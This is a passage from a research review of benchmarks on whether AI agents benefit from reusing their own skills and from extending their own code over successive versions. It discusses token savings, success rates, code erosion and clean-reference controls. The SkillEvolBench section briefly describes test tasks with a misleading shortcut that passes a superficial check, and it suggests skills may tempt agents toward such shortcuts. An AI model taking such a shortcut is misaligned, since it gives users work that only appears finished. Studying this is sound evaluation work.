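But much of the saving may not come from reuse. Without skills, the agent called basic tools one at a time, and every intermediate result passed through its context window. A skill passes those results from one line of code to the next, but so would a script that the agent ran once and deleted. A fairer control would let the agent write scripts but not keep them. The token averages also cover only tasks that the agent completed both with and without skills, so they leave out any task where a bad skill wasted tokens and caused a failure.

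The savings sometimes shrank when models reused skills on different tasks. Claude used 76% fewer tokens on hard tasks when it had skills from those same tasks, but only 19% fewer when its skills came from easier tasks in the same families. Gemini's savings were almost equal in the two cases, at 42% and 41%.

Token use also depended on which model had written the skill. On eight hard tasks, skills written by Claude reduced token use by 54% to 81% for all four models that ran them. With skills written by MiniMax, the change ranged from an 18% reduction to a 48% increase. When the agents could build skills out of other skills, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%. In one failure, a low-level skill returned no temperament for a rare dog breed. The skill above it crashed on the missing value, and so did the one above that.

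### Doing the same task twice: EvoClawBench

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can learn a skill from its own completed run. Its 100 tasks contain 502 sub-problems, such as extracting the same fields from five documents. Each agent did every task three ways. In the first, it worked without skills. In the second, it wrote a skill before attempting the task, then used it in a fresh session. In the third, it attempted the task, wrote a skill from a summary of that run and its grades, and did the task again in a fresh session.

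The table shows average scores for agents running in nanobot, one of two scaffolds in the study.

| Model | No skill | Skill written beforehand | Skill written after a run | Skills written (before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 101 / 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.5 | 99 / 99 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 100 / 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 27 / 0 |
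| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5 | 59.9 | 54.3 | 70 / 39 |

DeepSeek wrote no skills after its first runs, so a bad skill can't explain its collapse to a score of 1.0. The other scaffold, OpenClaw, had two similar collapses, also with no skills written. Peng and colleagues treat these drops as evidence that self-written skills have mixed effects, but a fault in the runs seems more likely.

In the other nanobot rows, skills changed the score by less than four points in either direction, and each figure comes from a single run. This was close to the easiest possible test of reuse, because the second attempt repeated the same task with the same files. Qwen had plenty of room to improve, though GPT-5.4 had almost none. The scaffold made far more difference than the skills did. Without skills, GPT-5.4 scored 96.1 in nanobot and 18.6 in OpenClaw.

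Peng and colleagues also measured the break-even point, on 12 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini in OpenClaw. The tasks cost \$1.26 in total without skills, \$3.75 with skills written beforehand and \$4.13 with skills written after a run. Most of the extra money went on writing the skills, a cost that later jobs could share. But runs that used a finished skill were no cheaper than runs without one, so $c-s$ was zero or negative and the skills would never recover the tokens or dollars spent on writing them. They did save some time, which would make up for the time spent writing them after 14 reuses if they were written beforehand, or nine if written after a run. The agent already averaged 81% on these 12 tasks, compared with 19% on the whole benchmark, so skills had less room to help here than they might have elsewhere.

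The gains in score are uncertain. In a check on four tasks, a skill written beforehand raised the average score by 4 points, an irrelevant skill by 1.5, and an empty one by almost 20. The empty skill's gain may be due to chance, since each condition had only one run, or to the instructions that came with the skill. But because the empty skill gained so much more, the 4-point gain is little evidence that the content of the written skill helped.

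### Changed tasks: SkillEvolBench

A useful library has to help with jobs that differ from the ones it came from. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 180 tasks in 30 families. Each family has three learning tasks and three test tasks that call for the same procedure. One family involves converting mixed date formats and other inconsistent data before sorting, much like the Leeds job.

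During the learning tasks, a separate call to the model can write or revise a skill, using a summary of each run and test feedback. The researchers then freeze the library. In the first test task, the need for the skill is hidden inside a broader request. The second has a shortcut that would pass a superficial check. In the date family, that could be a fix that works only for the formats in the sample. The third requires the agent to combine the skill with others.

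Ten models ran in Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. Without skills, they succeeded on an average of 34.7% of the test tasks.

| What the agent had from the learning tasks | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Shortened records of its own runs | +2.9 |
| Starter skill edited by people, revised after every learning task | +0.8 |
| Its own skill, revised after every learning task | +0.4 |
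| Starter skill edited by people, revised only after failures | −0.7 |
| Starter skill edited by people, never revised | −2.4 |
| Its own skill, revised only after failures | −2.6 |
| Its own skill, written before any task and never revised | −2.6 |

Each model attempted 90 test tasks, so even the largest of these changes is fewer than three tasks per model. The agents that did best had only records of their earlier work, not skills. Lei, Wan and colleagues conclude that turning records into skills discards details that later tasks need.

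A skill can also include the wrong details. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 38.9% of the learning tasks without skills, and on 48.9% when it repeated them with its own finished skills. On the test tasks, the same skills lowered its success rate from 37.8% to 32.2%. This would happen if the skills recorded details of particular episodes, like the Leeds column names, which are still correct when the agent repeats the old task.

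Results also differed across the three kinds of test task. When the agent wrote its own skills and revised them after every learning task, the average success rate rose from 38% to 41% on tasks that changed the context and from 22% to 24% on tasks that combined several skills, but fell from 44% to 41% on tasks with a misleading shortcut. Skills might make shortcuts more tempting by giving the agent a ready answer, but these differences are each smaller than one task per model.

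Longer skills did not solve the problem. The researchers ran a version in which every revision had to add or update a script, reference file or other resource. Gemini 3 Flash built one of the largest libraries under this rule, and its success rate on the test tasks dropped from 35.6% to 27.8%. With starter skills, the average success rate under the same rule was no different from the rate without skills, and each task cost 12 cents more.

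### Where finding and applying a skill go wrong

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with cleaned-up records made from the same earlier runs. When agents repeated the tasks, they succeeded in 59.1% of runs without earlier material, 55.9% with the records and 61.9% with the skills. Skills led records by 6 points (95% interval about 1 to 11). Their 3-point gain over no earlier material could be zero, because its interval runs from −2 to 8.

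Skills beat records here, the opposite of the result in SkillEvolBench. The length of the records may be part of the reason. Agents with records ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 4.4% for agents with skills, probably because the records were full of dead ends. In SkillEvolBench, agents received shortened records from the relevant family. However, on 83 tasks with complete token counts, agents used fewer tokens per success with records (about 658,000) than with skills (about 749,000).

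One task shows what a good skill adds. The agent had to speed up an online checkout that requests a user, some settings and the user's profile. The profile request needs the user's details but not the settings. With the records, the agent wrote code that waited for both the user and the settings before requesting the profile, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the 800 limit. The skill included an instruction to start each request as soon as the information it needs has arrived, and with it the checkout took about 712 milliseconds. In two thirds of cases, the skill helped mainly by giving the agent a procedure like this one, while it supplied missing facts in only 4.5%.

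A skill's usefulness also depends on whether the runs it was drawn from succeeded. On a set of command-line tasks, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59% of the time without skills, 75% with skills drawn from five successful runs and 52% with skills drawn from five failed runs. The skill's author also needs to be told which runs succeeded. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, skills written from three successes and two failures led to a 75% success rate when the author had this information and 40% when it didn't. Without it, an agent may write skills from its own mistakes.

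Finding the right skill gets harder as the library grows. Jiang, Huang and colleagues placed each task's correct skills among others, in collections of 5 to 100. When a program picked the skill whose description best matched the task, it was right 88% of the time in the smallest collections and 77% in the largest. When the other skills were similar to the correct ones, its accuracy fell from 71% to 53%. Agents doing the tasks were much less selective. Of the skills they opened, 30% were correct in the smallest collections and only 3% in the largest.

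Yet their success rate hardly changed, going from 36% to 39%. They usually still opened the correct skill along with many others, and sometimes a related skill helped. Unnecessary skills may therefore raise the cost of a task before they lower the success rate, since reading each one uses tokens.

An agent can also open the right skill and still fail. In 10% of the runs with skills, the agent failed after ignoring the skill's advice or applying it where it didn't fit. In the running example, a 10% failure rate would raise the break-even point from eight jobs to ten.

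### Instructions written by people: SkillsBench

The largest gains come from skills that people wrote. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software. Most would take a human specialist over an hour, and 28 would take more than four hours. Each task comes with skills that contain expert advice for that kind of problem but not the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

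The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models probably know most of the procedures already. If METR's average slope held on these tasks, which nobody has tested, the software gain would correspond to a time horizon about 1.7 times as long. The average gain probably overstates how much skills help in general, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

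The benefit also depends on the scaffold. The same skills added 18.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. SkillsBench also puts each task's skills in the agent's working folder beforehand. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) instead made the agent choose among more skills or search a collection of 34,000, and much of the benefit disappeared.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting each task. These skills lowered the agents' success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with using no skills, while human-written skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the self-written skills contained errors stated with confidence, the agents never opened others, and writing them took effort away from the task. Self-written skills also rarely improved accuracy in *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment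 work, even though nearly all the models opened them in 97.7% of episodes.

In an earlier version of SkillsBench, self-written skills lowered the score by only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. Human-written skills also lowered the score on 16 of that version's 84 tasks, by 39.3 points in the worst case. The earlier and current versions are not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 of 86 tasks in one earlier version remain in the current set, some with changes.

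Self-written skills did poorly in SkillsBench, but the agents wrote them before they had any results to store. The result shows that models are bad at guessing a procedure in advance, and is weak evidence about reuse. Skills drawn from successful runs did much better in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, but the agents were repeating the same tasks. In SkillEvolBench, where the tasks changed, the best self-written skills added less than half a point. PAST-Bench, whose later jobs also depend on earlier sessions, found only a small gain for procedures.

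The starter skills in SkillEvolBench didn't help much either, even though people had edited them. But the researchers had left gaps in the skills on purpose, to see whether the agents would fill them. So good instructions clearly help an agent, but there is still only weak evidence that agents can write such instructions from their own work.

A human-written skill also has to save enough work to make up for the time an expert spent writing it, and the success rates in SkillsBench don't include that time. The expert's time can be spread across everyone who uses the skill, though, while the date function has to make up for the work of writing it within one firm's nine later jobs. The audits of library systems also found a problem with uncounted effort, since LEGO-Prover lost most of its lead once the baseline had an equal budget.

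## Building on one's own code through successive changes

Software is a natural test of reuse because an agent asked to extend a program it wrote last month has to start from that program, whereas it can ignore a stored skill. The agent can build on the old code, work around it or throw it away. Depending on how well it designed the program, the next change may be a small addition or a rewrite of most of the code. METR's self-contained tasks can't be used to measure this difference, because nobody asks the agent for a second version.

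This test skips some of the steps that made the nine later date jobs hard. The agent's code is already saved, and the agent knows where to find it. But it still has to guess what later versions will need while writing the first one, and then change old code without breaking what already works.

### Whose code, and which requirements

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents build 36 programs from scratch and then extend them, producing three to eight versions of each and 196 in total. Each version starts in a new session, where the agent sees only its own folder and the new specification, not the tests or later specifications. The specification describes the program's external behavior and leaves its internal structure to the agent. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the work, argues for this kind of benchmark on the grounds that nobody can know at the outset every feature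 a program will need.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from human code instead. It divides stretches of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. The agent gets a milestone's specification after submitting that milestone's prerequisites, and it keeps working on the code it has already changed.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of snapshots from Python projects, on average 233 days apart. Agents get up to 20 rounds to turn the earlier snapshot into the later one. In each round, one agent looks at the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code. Both agents are allowed to read the tests but not to run them.

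In each of the 48 tasks in *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with the human-written code of one release and must make all the changes in the next release's notes at once. It carries nothing from one task to another, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can build on its own code.

| Benchmark | Code at the start | Agent's changes carried forward | Later requirements | Main scores |
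|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | None | Yes | Hidden | Versions that pass all tests; code quality |
| SWE-Milestone | Human | Yes | Hidden until the agent hands in earlier work | New tests passed and old tests broken |
| SWE-CI | Human | Yes | Visible in the tests | Progress toward the later snapshot; old tests broken |
| SWE-EVO | Human | No | None | Tasks that pass all tests |

### A search tool in five versions

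In one SlopCodeBench problem, code_search, the model has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for an exact piece of text or a regular expression (a formula for matching text). The quickest way to pick out those files is to check whether each file name ends in .py. But the specification contains a hint that later versions will cover other languages, since every search rule has a "languages" field in which "python" is the only value allowed.

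The second version adds JavaScript and C++. An agent that kept file endings and their languages in a table only has to add a few rows, while one that scattered checks for Python through the program has to find and change each of them.

In the third version, users can search by structure. A pattern such as `print($X)` should match a call to `print` with any expression inside the brackets. Regular expressions handle this poorly because brackets can be nested, as in `print(f(g(a)))`. For each language, the agent needs a parser, a program that works out the structure of code. If it built its tool around regular expressions, it may now have to replace the core.

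The fourth version adds more ways to select code and can fix matches automatically, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. A new language now needs a parser as well as a file extension. If the agent gave its first three parsers a common interface, it can add three more through that interface. Otherwise it has to repeat much of its earlier work for each new language.

By the fifth version of one solution that Orlanski and colleagues published, most of the decision logic was in a single 117-line function, with a branch for each kind of rule. Adding a branch was probably the easiest way to add each feature at the time.

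Claude Opus 4.7 produced a clearer case in forge, a problem with eight versions. The program's main function started at 38 lines and used a standard Python module to read the command-line options. By the last version, the function had 240 lines and no longer used the module. Although the agent had the whole program available, it wrote two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, where one helper function could have handled them all.

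### Measuring the decline in quality

Orlanski and colleagues call this kind of growth structural erosion. They first give every function $f$ a mass

$$m(f) = C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}$$

where $L$ is its number of lines and $C$ is its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a $C$ above 10. In forge, the main function went from a $C$ of 13 to 92, so its mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

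Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. For comparison, the researchers measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories at up to 30 points in their history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

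The growth rates are only roughly comparable, because writing a new version of a small program doesn't take the same amount of work as making the changes between two sampled commits in a large one. The difference in level is harder to dismiss, since it appears in repositories of every size, from hobby projects to major frameworks.

Chen and colleagues found something similar with other measures when they compared code by 20 models with human solutions. Fifteen of the models did better than the humans on Pylint, which checks things like line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account.

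It is less clear whether this decline makes the next change fail. In SlopCodeBench, a program's erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests the agent passed on the next version (−0.018) and only a weak correlation with that version's cost (0.167). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502).

The researchers also told three models to avoid a list of bad habits, such as very large functions and needless checks. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of versions that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. That share dropped slightly for GPT-5.4 and stayed the same for GPT-5.3 Codex. The longer instructions may have distracted the models, so these results don't isolate the effect of tidier code. Still, if erosion were the main reason agents fail at later versions, cutting it by more than half should have produced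 some improvement.

### What a low score on changing code can show

No agent solved all the versions of any SlopCodeBench problem. The next table gives results for five of the 15 models as shares of all 196 versions.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed all tests of the new version | Passed the new version's core tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% |
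| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |

Models of the same generation score far higher on isolated coding tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-5 solved 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but 21% of those in SWE-EVO. It concludes that success on isolated issues doesn't establish that an agent can plan over a long period or preserve earlier behavior. That is right, but the gap can't show that GPT-5 scored lower on SWE-EVO because it lacks these abilities.

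SWE-EVO is the best evidence that a large drop in score need not mean a model has trouble building on its own code. Le and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified but 22.9% on SWE-EVO, where the best model, GPT-5.4, reached only 25%. No agent in SWE-EVO works on its own earlier code, so trouble doing so cannot explain the 50-point drop. The obvious explanation is that the tasks are larger. The human solutions change 611 lines on average, compared with about 33 in the original SWE-bench. Under the constant failure rate discussed earlier, a task equal to 4.6 ordinary issues would be enough to bring 72.8% down to 22.9%.

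In SlopCodeBench, accumulated errors lower the scores as well. A version counts as fully correct only if it also passes the tests of all earlier versions, so if the agent never fixes a mistake in version 2, no later version can count as fully correct. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests on 28.1% of versions, but it failed an older test on nearly half of those. The middle column of the table leaves out the old tests, but the agent was still working on its own code, so that column doesn't show what the agent could have done from a better starting point.

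The share of versions that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a version rose 2.2-fold. Both changes would be expected if the agents' old code made later work harder, but also if the specification writers left the hard features until last.

SWE-CI has the same difficulty. Most of its 20 models broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of the projects, and only two Claude Opus models broke none in over half. But the agents tended to meet the easy requirements in the first few rounds, so the later rounds contained the ones they had already failed to meet. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models.

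### The clean-reference control

To separate these explanations, researchers can run every step twice, once from the code the agent has produced so far and once from a clean reference version, the code the human developers had at that point. Both runs use the same specification and tests, so a difference in score can't be due to the size of the step.

Deng and colleagues compared models that started each milestone from the reference code with models that continued from their own. Frontier models scored over 80% when starting from the reference. When agents continued from their own code, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands scaffold. In their developers' own scaffolds, Opus 4.6 scored 36%, GPT-5.3-Codex 29% and Gemini 3 Pro 24%. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

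This is strong evidence that something harmful builds up as an agent works. How large the harm looks depends partly on the scoring, which combines the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass with a measure of how many old tests it breaks:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{fixed}}{\text{required}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed}+1}{\text{fixed}+\text{broken}+1}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. A typical milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests and breaks 50 old ones, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.26 and its score is 0.42, although more than 99% of the old tests still pass. A score of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean that the agent did less than half the work, though users might well be unhappy with the 50 failures.

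The agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, while their precision leveled off early. Deng and colleagues traced Opus 4.6's failures and found that a growing share came from earlier milestones, including bugs that stopped later tests from running. Models can also do worse after seeing their own errors, but these bugs are in the files, so clearing the context window wouldn't remove them.

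The control does not rule out that a growing context caused part of the drop. An agent that continued from its own code also kept its session, with older text summarized when the window filled up, while an agent that got the reference started afresh. Some evidence suggests that context growth was not the cause. Claude Code kept the amount of text under control throughout the one long run that Deng and colleagues plotted. In the first half of a project, after the opening stage, agents that kept their session also typically needed about 17% fewer turns per milestone than they did when starting afresh. Deng and colleagues think this was because the agents did not have to explore the code again. If so, carrying earlier work forward has a real benefit, though fewer turns could also mean less checking.

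A fuller version of the control would change one thing at a time:

| Code at the start of a step | Session | Likely cause of a drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | New | (baseline) |
| Clean reference | Continued | Growing context |
| Agent's own, with failed tests repaired | Continued | Code that works but is hard to extend |
| Agent's own, as it stands | Continued | Earlier bugs |

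SWE-Milestone provides only the first and last rows. The second row would be awkward to run because the agent would remember writing code that is no longer there. Using new sessions throughout, as SlopCodeBench does, would avoid that problem and make the context the same in every row.

### When the inherited code passes its tests

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared working agent code with working human code. They took real issues from four benchmarks and emptied the functions each issue concerns, leaving only the names and inputs. An agent filled the functions in again, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed all the existing tests and still had the original issue. The same model then tried to fix the issue twice, once in its own version of the code and once in the human version.

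The table shows the share of issues that each model fixed in SWE-bench Pro, the largest of the four benchmarks.

| Model | Building on human code | Building on its own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | 38.6% | −7.7 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 39.8% | +0.8 |
| GLM 4.7 | 45.2% | 32.0% | −13.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6% | 36.7% | −6.9 |

Nobody has tested whether METR's average slope holds for these issues, but if it does, Claude's drop would correspond to a time horizon about 30% shorter. That matters, but these differences are far smaller than the drop of over 40 points in SWE-Milestone. The comparison suggests that most of the larger drop comes from bugs that agents leave behind, and less from working code that is hard to extend.

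The two studies used different models, however, and Patel and colleagues tested only one follow-on change. Their agents also filled in an average of only three or four functions inside a design that humans had chosen. An agent that picks the wrong structure for a search tool can create much bigger problems for itself than it could by writing those few functions. Their average results changed in the same direction, dropping 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

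The results are also noisy, since each model made only one attempt per issue. In 454 cases, a model succeeded with one version of the code and failed with the other, and in 36% of those cases it succeeded with the agent-written version.

Patel and colleagues looked for features of the code that predicted which version would fail. Standard measures of complexity in the inherited code did not predict this, which agrees with the weak results for erosion in SlopCodeBench. The clearest predictor in that code was a change in how it handled bad input or errors. For example, an agent's function might return nothing where the human one raised an error. The odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change. A model that reviewed the failures attributed about a fifth of them to these changes.

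Human code may do better only partly because it is easier to extend. People working with the human code wrote the tests for the follow-on issue, so those tests can depend on details of its behavior that no earlier test checked. An agent's function could be just as easy to build on and still fail them. The projects are also public, so a model trained on later versions of them might continue the human code more easily. Both problems would exaggerate the advantage of human code, here and in SWE-Milestone.

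The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better. In SWE-Milestone, Claude Sonnet's score rose from 15% to 30% between versions 4.5 and 4.6. But in SlopCodeBench, three successive Claude Opus models each passed every test on only 8% to 10% of the versions of their code.

A clean reference shows how an agent's earlier code compares with what a human would have left it, but not whether the earlier code saved the agent any work. Measuring that would require the agent to also write each version from an empty folder, given all the specifications so far, much as the matched control takes away an agent's persistent store. If the agent could write the fifth version of the search tool just as well that way, with no more work, the first four versions would have saved it nothing. Orlanski and colleagues did drop any problem that a frontier agent could solve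 in a single shot. That makes their benchmark harder, but an agent's old code could still help or hinder it on the remaining problems.
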